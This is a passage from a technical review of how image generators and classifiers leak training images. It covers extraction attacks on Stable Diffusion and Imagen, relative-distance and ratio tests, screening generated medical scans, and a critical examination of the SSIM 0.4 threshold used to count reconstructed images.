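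Stable Diffusion, a public generator that makes pictures from captions, sometimes copied its training images. Somepalli and colleagues gave it 9,000 captions from its training data and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and many of these contained copied content. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it probably missed copies. None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption had produced it. Certain phrases mattered more than whole captions. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

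A similarity score of 0.5 does not prove copying. In the ImageNet experiment, scores reached about 0.65, but the highest-scoring images closely resembled training images without being copies. Some of the highest scores came from classes whose images all look alike, such as bananas.

### Extraction from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The attack that set the pattern for later work is by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which other papers usually cite as Carlini et al. They wanted nearly identical copies of whole images, and their attacker knows the captions of some training images. The procedure for Stable Diffusion had four steps:

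1. Find duplicated training images. Comparing the pixels of all 160 million would have taken too long, so they converted each image to 512 numbers with CLIP and treated images with very similar numbers as near-duplicates.
2. Take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generate 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total.
3. Look for clusters. Different random starting points normally give different pictures for the same caption. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures are all nearly identical to one another, predict that they copy a training image.
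4. Rank the clusters by how close their members are, and compare the outputs with the training images.

In the third step, unrelated pictures were often close in ordinary pixel distance, for example because they all had grey backgrounds. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided each 512-by-512-pixel picture into 16 tiles, measured the distance for each tile and kept the largest. Two pictures then count as nearly identical only if they are similar in every tile.

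The final comparison used the square root of the MSE, written $\ell_2$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.15 or less, equivalent to an MSE of at most 0.0225, counted as a match. Heavy JPEG compression changes a picture by about 0.02 on average, so 0.15 allows visible differences.

The attack found 94 matches, about one for every 3,700 captions. Nasr and colleagues also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye and report 13 more near-copies, but give a total of 109 instead of 107. The ranking worked well, identifying 50 copies before the first false alarm. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

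This rate is much lower than the 1.88% from Somepalli and colleagues, even though Nasr and colleagues chose captions that were likely to work. The main reason is probably that the two studies define a copy differently. Somepalli and colleagues count a reused sofa in a new room as a copy, but Nasr and colleagues don't. Nasr and colleagues also don't count a recognisable new picture of Barack Obama if it is far from every training photograph.

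Nasr and colleagues applied the same attack to Imagen, a larger generator that Google had not released. They used only the 1,000 most duplicated images and extracted 23. This 2.3% rate is not directly comparable with the rate for Stable Diffusion, because the 350,000 captions used in that attack included many images with fewer duplicates. In a test that allows a better comparison, they tried to extract the training images that differed most from their neighbours. They extracted 3 of 500 from Imagen, all of which appeared only once in the training set, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Duplication makes extraction much easier, but the Imagen results show that it is not necessary.

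### Later attacks on large generators

Generating 175 million pictures takes a lot of computation. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, achieved similar results with several orders of magnitude fewer network evaluations by using what the generator produces in a single step. The attack extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Webster also found "template verbatims", outputs that reproduce most of a training picture but not all of it. To recognise one, a researcher has to find the original and mask the parts that differ. Newer systems produced them even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

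Many people fine-tune a public generator on a few of their own pictures and share the result. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attacker who downloads both the fine-tuned model and the original, and so has the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The attacker may also know the pictures' captions, because some people publish them with the model.

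Generators that take no caption are harder to attack because the attacker can't steer them towards a memorized picture, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. SIDE, a method described in the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), partly makes up for this by training a classifier on the generator's outputs and using the classifier's categories in place of captions.

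### Small generators and a relative distance

To study the causes of copying, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 generators without captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They generated about 65,000 images with each, just over a million in total, and compared them with the training set. They don't call this an attack, because a real attacker would not have the training set.

A fixed distance failed here. Even with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to many training images. Nasr and colleagues also tried SSIM and distances between CLIP features, but neither identified copies reliably. Instead, they compared the distance to the nearest training image $x$ with the average distance to the 50 nearest:

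$$\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{0.5 \times \text{average distance from } \hat{x} \text{ to its 50 nearest training images}}.$$

One generated image of a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image. If its 50 nearest training images were 0.07 away on average, the result would be about 1.7. A real copy was slightly further from its training image, at 0.07, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away, so the result is at most about 0.7. A low result therefore means that the output is much closer to one training image than to most others.

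By this measure, the generators had reproduced 1,280 different training images, or about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. On similar generators that took class labels, however, membership inference identified over 70% of the training images while mistaking 1% of the others for training images.

Nasr and colleagues also sampled a million images from each of seven published CIFAR-10 generators. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, where lower is better.

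| Generator | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

OpenAI-DDPM reproduced twice as many training images as the GAN of equal quality. Some images also seem easier to extract from any generator. A GAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 extracted from the diffusion models, while chance alone would give an overlap of about 10.

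Nasr and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the swap test. They masked the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they had generators fill in the missing half 5,000 times and kept the ten versions that scored best in a membership test. These versions were substantially closer to the original when the generator had trained on that image than when it had not, so the likeness came partly from the training image and not only from the visible half.

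### The ratio test

Many later papers use a simpler relative measure. Let $d_1$ be the distance from an output to its nearest training image and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. The ratio test counts the output as a copy if

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \frac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose the images have four pixels and a generator produces the image (0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The table gives the ordinary Euclidean distance from this image to each of three training images.

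| Training image | Pixel values | Distance from the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.50 |

The ratio is 0.14/0.71 = 0.20, so the test flags the output as a copy of A. If the training set also contained a near-duplicate of A, with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its distance from the output would be 0.17. The ratio would then rise to 0.82 and the test would no longer flag the output, even though the output and its distance from A have not changed. With two exact copies of A in the training set, the ratio would be 1, or 0/0 if the output matched them perfectly.

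Duplicates make copying more likely and keep a relative test from detecting it. The average over 50 neighbours is more robust, because one duplicate hardly changes it, but 50 duplicates would defeat it too. The images that Nasr and colleagues extracted most often from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. Anyone who uses a relative test should first merge duplicates into one item.

The ratio test rejects blends. An equal mixture of two training images is equally far from both, so if they are its nearest neighbours, the ratio is 1 even when the MSE is low.

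In *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (November 2026), Koutlis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos applied the test, which they credit to Yoon and colleagues (2023), to small-image generators. The paper is mainly about training a new generator from an existing one without stored pictures. They tested the new generators, the existing ones and generators trained in the usual way, on CIFAR-10 and on collections of human and animal faces. They drew 10,000 pictures from most generators and 5,000 from the existing face generators, and counted a training image and its mirror image as one.

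The test flagged none of the generated images, whose smallest ratio was 0.58, but it flagged 19 of the 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images. Koutlis and colleagues take this as evidence that the test can detect near-duplicates, since some CIFAR-10 test images closely resemble training images. It also means that the test can't show why two images are alike. If a generator had produced those 19 images, the test would have classified them as copies, so a count of flagged outputs should be compared with the count for held-out images.

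The count of zero may differ from the 2023 results for CIFAR-10 only because the sample was smaller. Finding no copies among 10,000 outputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The two published diffusion models in the 2023 experiments reproduced 232 and 301 different images per million outputs, or about 2 to 3 per 10,000. The tests also differ, and one third is a stricter cut-off than some researchers use. Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) set it at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, in *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*. The smallest ratio that Koutlis and colleagues found almost equals that value.

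### Training-set size, duplicates and training length

In recent studies, generators copy more when the training set is small and training is long. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained six diffusion models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. They regularly drew 10,000 outputs during training and applied the ratio test. After about a million training steps, every output was a copy for every training set size except 4,096. With small grey images of faces, training on 128 images led to heavy copying, while training on 10,240 led to copying only after about 100,000 steps.

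Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, report that Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time at which a generator starts to produce good pictures hardly depends on the size of the training set, but the time at which it starts to copy grows roughly in proportion to it. If 10,240 images allow 100,000 training steps before copying begins, 50,000 images would allow about 490,000. This is consistent with the results of Koutlis and colleagues, who stopped at 400,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and found no copies, although their networks and batch sizes were different.

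In the ImageNet experiments, the loss on held-out images kept falling while the generators were copying training images. Developers often stop training when this loss stops improving, which would have been too late to prevent the copying. Sule and colleagues propose tracking the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the pixels of an image change. The average curvatures for training and held-out images are similar at first and separate when copying begins. Developers can measure this difference without generating images, but it doesn't predict how often the generator will reproduce a particular image.

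Kim and colleagues' test needs no training images. In the last steps of sampling, a network that has memorized its training set has to move its output towards a single image at a speed that grows without limit as the noise disappears. If the speeds stay moderate, the network has not memorized its training set, but high speeds don't prove that it has.

Removing duplicate training images reduces extraction, but how much depends on the collection. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of extracted images fell from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect for web-scale collections, where extraction depended more strongly on duplication. They also tried differential privacy, but training failed even with a weak guarantee of ε around 50.

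Weight decay helped the attacker in small classifiers, but stronger weight decay reduced copying by diffusion models in earlier experiments summarised by Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. In the same body of work, generators that take captions or labels copied more than those that don't, even when the labels were random.

An attacker may be able to recover a training image from a small part of it. Elgorni and Lucibello used subsets of CIFAR-10 to train generators that fill in hidden pixel values. When the training set was small, these generators accurately restored a training image from 5% of its values, about 154 of 3,072. The share of copies among pictures generated from scratch also rose as the training set shrank.

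### Screening medical images

Hospitals and researchers sometimes propose sharing generated scans instead of real ones to protect patients. This fails to protect patients if the generator copies its training scans. A brain scan can identify a patient even without a name, because brain folds differ between people. Scardace and colleagues report two results by Dar and colleagues. In 2023, diffusion models memorized up to 59% of their training scans under certain conditions. In a larger study in 2026, models memorized over 37% of patient records, and nearly 70% of the generated scans were copies of a patient's scan.

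To find such copies, an auditor has to compare every generated scan with every training scan. SSIM remains fairly stable when scan quality drops, but it is slow on large collections and fails when one scan is slightly shifted or rotated. In September 2026, Scardace and colleagues published DeepSSIM++, a network that predicts the SSIM two scans would have if properly aligned.

They first trained a diffusion model on 2,195 brain slices. To make copying more likely, they duplicated images, trained for longer and gave each scan a unique caption. The model produced 65,850 slices, which made about 144.5 million pairs of real and generated images. For a selection of these pairs, they aligned the two slices, evened out the brightness and calculated the SSIM. They then altered both slices at random, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and trained the network to turn each slice into 256 numbers,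 so that the cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers matched the SSIM from before the alterations.

A pair counts as unrelated if the predicted score is at most 0.76, as an exact duplicate if it is at least 0.92, and as a near-duplicate in between. The lower cut-off is nearly twice the 0.4 that researchers use for images reconstructed from classifiers, because slices from different patients share so much anatomy.

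Three experts labelled 8,780 pairs for the test. The table gives the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three categories.

| Method | Aligned pairs | Shifted or altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| Pixel distance | 81.6% | 31.1% |
| SSCD features | 66.2% | 41.8% |

SSIM is the best method when the slices line up but one of the worst when they don't. DeepSSIM++ loses little accuracy on altered pairs, although it recognised only 58% of the exact duplicates among them as exact. For about 200 million pairs, SSIM took 90 minutes on a graphics processor, while DeepSSIM++ took about 5 seconds.

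A person still has to check the results. With 144.5 million pairs, one false alarm per thousand would leave more than 144,000 pairs to check. Scardace and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their own brain scans and acknowledge that the right values depend on the data. A hospital would therefore have to set new cut-offs for a different kind of scan, using pairs that experts have labelled.

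## Where the 0.4 threshold came from and how scores are computed

Researchers chose the 0.4 threshold for images reconstructed from classifiers informally, by looking at pairs of images from their own experiments. Pairs with an SSIM above about 0.4 usually looked alike. Later papers adopted this threshold and parts of a procedure that turns thousands of candidate reconstructions into one score per training image.

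### From an example to a definition

Haim and colleagues mentioned a threshold of 0.4 once, when describing their plot of SSIM against the network's output. They wrote that "good reconstructions (e.g., SSIM> 0.4)" came from images on the margin. They gave no reason for choosing 0.4 and did not count the images that scored above it.

In 2023, Buzaglo and colleagues made the 0.4 threshold a rule in their workshop paper on networks with several classes. They needed to count reconstructions to show that these networks reveal more training images than two-class networks do. They called 0.4 a "simple rule of thumb" and defended it in an appendix. Their longer paper of the same year repeats most of that appendix and makes the rule a definition, under which a candidate is a "good reconstruction" if its SSIM with its matched training image is at least 0.4. That paper uses this definition for all its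 counts of good reconstructions.

As evidence for the threshold, the appendix has a figure that shows the best reconstructions next to their training images, with the SSIM above each pair. Scores above 0.4 are in blue and lower ones in red. Buzaglo and colleagues report that, to a human, almost all the blue pairs look similar, but so do some of the red ones, so the rule misses some good reconstructions. They made this judgement themselves and don't give the number of exceptions on either side of the threshold.

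They tentatively object to LPIPS because its networks were trained on much larger photographs. The longer paper's main text calls such measures ineffective at 32 by 32 pixels, but its appendix says only that it is unclear whether LPIPS would be better than SSIM. They report no test of LPIPS.

Both papers describe deciding whether a reconstruction is good as an unsolved problem. Buzaglo and colleagues write that no artificial measure will agree fully with human perception, and that the question is beyond the scope of their work. The longer paper adds that all other work on data reconstruction has the same problem, and cites the heuristic that Carlini and colleagues (2023) devised for image generators in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

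Later papers state the rule more confidently. Oz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both earlier works had established SSIM as a good measure for CIFAR-10 images and had defined 0.4 as the threshold for sufficient similarity. This describes the 2023 papers fairly, except that it omits their doubts, but the 2022 paper had only given an example. In 2026, Habani and colleagues wrote, without citing a source, that a score above 0.4 "is considered visually recognizable". Neither paper had human judges test the threshold on new pairs of images.

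### From candidates to a score

An attack on a network with 500 training images typically leaves the researchers with 100,000 candidates, from which they want one score per training image. The longer paper by Buzaglo and colleagues describes the procedure in most detail:

1. Normalise every candidate and every training image by subtracting its own mean pixel value and dividing by its own standard deviation.
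2. For each training image, compute the squared distance to every candidate, which makes 50 million comparisons in this example.
3. Keep the nearest candidate and all others whose distance is at most $B$ times as large. $B$ is 1.1 for MLPs and 1.5 for convolutional networks, values that Buzaglo and colleagues chose heuristically. Average the candidates kept, in their original form.
4. Add back the average training image, which the developer subtracted before training, and stretch the result linearly so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
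5. Compute the SSIM between the result and the training image.

The distance in the second step is a correlation in another form. If $r$ is the correlation between the pixel values of a training image $x$ and a candidate $y$, and $d$ is the number of pixel values, then expanding the square gives

$$\left\|\frac{x - \mu_x}{\sigma_x} - \frac{y - \mu_y}{\sigma_y}\right\|^2 = 2(d-1)(1-r).$$

The nearest candidate is therefore the one with the highest correlation, regardless of its brightness and contrast. This way of matching suits the attack because candidates often have the right pattern but with pixel values on the wrong scale.

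Buzaglo and colleagues say that the nearest candidate alone is enough, but that averaging several improves the visual quality. The gain can be large. If the candidates have equal contrast, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the training image, and their errors are independent, then the average of four has a correlation of 0.76 with the training image and the average of ten has 0.88. Real candidates probably share some of their errors, which would make the gain smaller. Because of the averaging, a published score may describe an image that no single run produced.

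Stretching puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary image, but it depends entirely on the lowest and highest pixel values. If all the values lie between 0.3 and 0.7 except for one stray pixel at 1.5, the stretch squeezes everything else into the bottom third of the range. It can also lower the score of a perfect reconstruction, because the procedure stretches the candidate but not the training image. If a foggy photograph has values only from 0.3 to 0.7, an exact copy would come out with 2.5 times the contrast, and a typical detailed window would score no more than about 0.69.

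Neither Haim and colleagues nor Buzaglo and colleagues state the window size they used for SSIM or how they handled colour. Both choices affect the score of a 32×32-pixel image.

### The earlier version of the procedure

Buzaglo and colleagues say they follow the protocol of Haim and colleagues, but the two descriptions differ. In the 2022 version, the stretching comes first. The researchers then compare images by normalised cross-correlation, which for two images of the same size is essentially the correlation $r$. They average all candidates that score more than 0.9 times the best score, compute the SSIM and sort the pairs.

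Both versions should therefore have the same nearest candidate in most cases, but they differ in which other candidates they include in the average. The table gives the lowest correlation a candidate can have and still be included.

| Correlation of the best candidate | 2022 rule | 2023 rule for MLPs | 2023 rule for convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
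| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

When the best candidate is very good, the 2023 rules admit only others that are nearly as good, but when it is poor, they admit more than the 2022 rule does. The rule for convolutional networks can then even admit candidates that don't resemble the training image at all. Stretching the candidates before averaging gives them all the same range, whereas in the 2023 version a high-contrast candidate influences the average more than a faint one.

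The 2022 paper also describes its matching in two ways. The appendix gives the correlation-based procedure, but in the text about the plot where 0.4 first appears, each training image is matched to the reconstruction with the highest SSIM. Choosing by SSIM gives a score at least as high as choosing by correlation from the same set of reconstructions, so it is unclear how the scores in that plot relate to the later counts.

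*Revealing Model Biases* (2023), which applies the 2022 attack to study what networks learn, uses the same pairing and averaging. It also ranks the pairs by SSIM, and notes that the comparison can cover only margin images, since the attack can't recover any others. The share of images recovered would be higher if calculated over the margin images than over the whole training set.

### The use of the true training images

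An attacker could not carry out this procedure because it uses the true training images to find the nearest candidates, choose which ones to average and compute the SSIM. The average image in the fourth step also comes from the training set. This is acceptable for testing whether the weights contain the images, but the counts do not measure how many images an attacker could pick out from 100,000 candidates.

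Oz and colleagues raise this point about the earlier papers and about their own main experiments. They think an attacker could look through thousands of candidate images by hand, though it would be slow. Doing the same with embeddings would be infeasible because each takes 30 minutes to turn into an image, so converting 25,000 of them would take about 17 months on one graphics processor.

Their clustering method chooses candidates without the training images, so its count of good reconstructions is closer to what an attacker could achieve. To see how much the number of clusters matters, they applied the method to 50,000 candidates from a CIFAR-10 network and kept the 150 largest clusters. They represented each cluster by its average or by the candidate nearest the average, and counted how many representatives had an SSIM above 0.4 with a training image in the same cluster. Once the number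 of clusters exceeded a certain small value, every setting gave a considerable number of good reconstructions.

The true images can also influence the attack's settings. Habani and colleagues chose the step size, the spread of the initial noise and the smoothing of the ReLU derivative by a random search for the highest average SSIM over the best 30 pairs. An attacker would have to choose these settings without knowing that score. The older papers avoid picking one setting by pooling the candidates from all their runs, but they then match each training image to the closest candidate from any run.

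### Other ways of matching

Buzaglo and colleagues' procedure can match one candidate to several training images. Habani and colleagues prevent this by using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets so that the total distance is as small as possible. Their normalised distance is essentially the same as Buzaglo and colleagues'.

Suppose candidate 1 is at distance 0.2 from training image A and 0.3 from B, while candidate 2 is at distance 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B. Matching each training image to its nearest candidate would assign candidate 1 to both. With one-to-one matching, pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total distance of 1.1, while pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 0.8, so the algorithm chooses the second option. Image A gets a worse score than it would with candidate 1, but the one-to-one rule prevents a single blurry candidate from counting as the reconstruction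 of a dozen similar images.

For networks that are invariant to rotations and reflections, Elbaz and colleagues compare a candidate with every rotated or reflected version of the training image and score it against the closest one. Otherwise, an attack that recovered a perfect mirror image would get a poor score.

Wen and colleagues match in the opposite direction, from each candidate to its nearest training image, so every failed candidate lowers the average. In one of their experiments, the attack by Haim and colleagues had an average SSIM between 0.052 and 0.093 for training sets of 100 to 20,000 images. If they had matched each training image to its nearest candidate instead, the candidates that ended as noise wouldn't have affected the average as long as each training image had one good match.

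Matching each candidate to its nearest training image can produce a high average SSIM even when the candidates match only a few training images, so Wen and colleagues also report coverage, the share of training images with at least one match. For DeepDream, a form of model inversion, the average SSIM in the same experiment rose from 0.391 with 100 training images to 0.688 with 20,000. Coverage fell from 7% to 0.07%, which means the candidates for the largest set were all nearest to the same 14 or so images.

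### Counts, lines and averages

Researchers now use 0.4 in several ways. Buzaglo and colleagues use it to count reconstructed training images, for example when they compare ten-class and two-class networks. They count each training image once, even if ten candidates match it well. A count is easy to understand, but it treats scores of 0.41 and 0.95 alike and leaves out a score of 0.39.

Habani and colleagues draw 0.4 as a dashed line on their plots. Some plots show each training image's SSIM against its distance from the decision boundary, and others show all the scores in descending order. Readers can see how many images lie just above or below the line, which they couldn't tell from only a count of the images above it.

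They also compare averages with the threshold. For networks trained with Adam and attacked without an image prior, the average SSIM over the best 30 pairs was at most 0.249, which they describe as well below the 0.4 recognizability level. However, Buzaglo and colleagues defended 0.4 as a threshold for single pairs, and an average can be above 0.4 when most pairs are below it, or the reverse. If 15 pairs score 0.7 and 15 score 0.05, half of the pairs pass but the average is 0.375. If 10 pairs score 0.9 and 20 score 0.16, the average is 0.41 although only a third pass.

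They had a good reason to look at the best 30 pairs instead of all 500. The table gives both averages for their two-class CIFAR-10 networks, without an image prior.

| Optimiser | All pairs | Best 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.099 | 0.229 |
| Adam | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Muon | 0.177 | 0.551 |

Over all pairs, Adam appears to leak more than SGD. Habani and colleagues explain that the candidates from Adam networks are generic pictures that slightly resemble many images. Adam's best 30 pairs are hardly better than the rest, which supports this explanation, although it is unclear from the paper whether the pairs are ranked by distance or by SSIM. Thirty pairs are also a different share of each training set, covering 60% of a set of 50 images but only 3% of a set of 1,000.

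### Who uses 0.4

The table compares the criteria in papers that recover training images, including some attacks from other branches of the field.

| Paper | Images | Size in pixels | Criterion | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 28 × 28, 32 × 32 | SSIM above 0.4, as an example | Comment on a plot |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, workshop paper | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | SSIM above 0.4 | Counts |
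| Buzaglo and colleagues, longer paper | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | SSIM of at least 0.4 | Counts |
| Oz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | SSIM above 0.4 | Counts of cluster representatives |
| Oz and colleagues | Food, animals and plants | 224 × 224 | Cosine similarity of embeddings above 0.75 | Counts |
| Habani and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 28 × 28, 32 × 32 | SSIM above 0.4 | Line on plots, level for averages |
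| Elbaz and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 28 × 28, 32 × 32 | No cut-off in the main results | Average structural dissimilarity |
| Balle and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 28 × 28, 32 × 32 | MSE below the average distance to the closest known picture | Success of the attack |
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion outputs | 512 × 512 | Root mean squared error of at most 0.15 | Counts |

Oz and colleagues derived their cut-off from the 0.4 rule, and they note that the resulting value of 0.75 may miss some reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4. Their photographs were large enough for LPIPS, but they needed a measure that worked on embeddings, before the slow step of converting them into images.

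On this evidence, 0.4 is the usual threshold in one line of research, which recovers small images from the final weights of classifiers. Most of these papers come from one circle of researchers. Niv Haim, Gilad Yehudai, Gal Vardi and Michal Irani co-wrote all four papers from 2022 to 2024 in the table that mention 0.4, and only Habani and colleagues are a separate group. The sample is small, and other papers may use the threshold too, but it is not a standard for the whole field. None of these papers applies an SSIM of 0.4 directly to images larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

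## Whether a score above 0.4 shows that a training image was recovered

When a paper reports that 40 training images have reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4, it is natural to conclude that the network has leaked 40 of its training images. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Two images that score above 0.4 look alike to a person.
2. If a candidate looks like a training image, it does so because the network trained on that image.
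3. A count above 0.4 means the same thing for different networks, so 101 images from one network show a larger leak than 40 from another.

### Whether people see a likeness

Buzaglo and colleagues based the threshold on their impression of pairs from their own experiments. The matching procedure had already put these pairs together, and a viewer who expects a match may well see one in a blurry picture.

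In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had independent viewers assess whether reconstructed images were recognisable. They used gradient inversion to make reconstructions from 14 classifiers on each of five image collections, and five people judged each reconstruction. For everyday objects, the annotators chose a class from a list of 20 or answered "none", and an image counted as recognisable if they gave the reconstruction the same class as the original. For faces and dog breeds, they saw the original and the reconstruction together and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Sun and colleagues included mismatched pairs so that annotators could not just answer yes every time.

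They then ranked the 14 classifiers by how many of their reconstructions people could recognise, and again by average SSIM. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. At 0.29, the rankings agree on which classifier leaks more in about 65% of pairs of classifiers, where guessing would give 50%. At 0.53, they agree in about 76% of pairs.

SSIM agreed least with the annotators on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. It did worse there than the other four measures tested, including plain squared error and LPIPS. LPIPS scored 0.40, although Buzaglo and colleagues had rejected it as ineffective for images this small. Sun and colleagues trained their own measure, SemSim, on the annotators' answers. When trained only on the other four collections, it scored 0.71 on CIFAR-100.

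The study gives reason to be cautious about SSIM, but it doesn't directly test the 0.4 threshold. It compared averages for whole classifiers, so it doesn't show how often people would accept a pair that scores 0.45 as a match. It also counted an image as leaked if annotators gave the original and the reconstruction the same label, such as "truck", even if the two trucks looked quite different.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) later found much larger errors in another automatic test. Model inversion researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count an attack as successful if this classifier assigns the candidate to the right person. The paper checked this test by showing each candidate to Google's Gemini 2.0 with four real photographs and asking whether they showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini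 answered yes for 94% of pairs showing the same person and no for 96% of the others. For one attack on a ResNet-18, the usual test gave a success rate of 91%, while Gemini's answers gave 28%.

SSIM should be less prone to this particular failure. Model inversion searches for images that a classifier accepts, and a second classifier with the same training data tends to accept the same misleading patterns. The weights-only attack never uses SSIM in its search, so it has no opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the measure. (Researchers who choose the attack's settings by SSIM do give it a little.)

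People can also recognise images that score below 0.4, such as the slightly shifted portrait of Einstein that Wang and Bovik tested, which scored 0.399. *PrivaDE* (2025), which proposes a way to assess data before a sale, treats a mean SSIM below 0.3 as visually unrecognisable. It bases this on earlier practice and on studies in which viewers rated the quality of images with such scores as very poor, but a very poor image can still show whose face it is.

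For small CIFAR-10 images, one can reasonably expect most pairs that score well above 0.4 to look alike, because Buzaglo and colleagues published examples that others can inspect. For scores near the threshold, and for other kinds of images, a researcher would have to ask people whether the pairs look alike.

### Typical images of a class

A reconstruction may obviously resemble a training image for reasons that have little to do with that image. The clearest case is on MNIST, where Wen and colleagues trained a VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on five classes of digits and attacked it with several methods. In this test, KEDMI and Revealer used a generator trained on the other five classes. DeepInversion uses statistics about the training images that some networks store in their layers. None of the three is designed to recover individual images. The table gives their average SSIM and the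 classifier's memorization score.

| Training images | Memorization score | KEDMI | DeepInversion | Revealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.459 | 0.376 | 0.367 |
| 500 | 0.028 | 0.508 | 0.414 | 0.402 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.461 | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.445 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.460 |
| 20,000 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.471 | 0.458 |

The memorization score is Feldman's label-based measure, which Wen and colleagues average over the first 1,000 training images. A score of 0.000 means that leaving a digit out of training makes no measurable difference to whether the classifier recognises it. The weights could still contain information about the digit's exact shape. But if the high SSIM scores came from recovering individual digits, they probably wouldn't rise as this measure falls to zero. A simpler explanation is that a well-drawn 3 resembles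 some other 3 in a large collection.

Wen and colleagues also report coverage as a percentage beside each score. For KEDMI with 20,000 digits, coverage is 16.57%, or about 3,300 digits, but this doesn't mean that the attack recovered them. Still, the average candidate scored above 0.5 against its nearest digit, so under the 0.4 rule many of those 3,300 would probably count as good reconstructions.

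### Blank and smooth regions

Part of the problem with MNIST is its black background. With some versions of SSIM, even an entirely black image can score above 0.4. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on networks that two parties run jointly, also reports scores for the foreground alone so that matching black pixels do not hide a failed reconstruction. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) warns that, for images in general, a high SSIM may come mostly from background unrelated to the private information. It recommends adding a test suited to the data, such as whether someone can identify the person in a reconstructed face.

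Colour photographs also have plain regions. If a patch of sky varies by only about four grey levels out of 255, a standard deviation of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, a completely flat patch of the same brightness scores 0.8 against it. This may explain why DeepDream scored so well on CIFAR-10 although its candidates matched only a handful of training images. DeepDream penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so its candidates tend to be smooth, and the few images they matched may have been the plainest in the collection.

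### Choosing the best of 100,000 candidates

Researchers often compare each training image with about 100,000 candidates and keep the best match, so a high score can arise by chance. As an invented example, suppose that the scores of unrelated candidates against a training image follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of 100,000 independent candidates would typically score about 0.40, and nearly half of 500 training images would pass the threshold even if none had leaked. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the expected number of passes would be below one. Real candidates are not independent and their scores need not follow a bell curve, so researchers have to measure the number of chance matches because they can't calculate it in advance.

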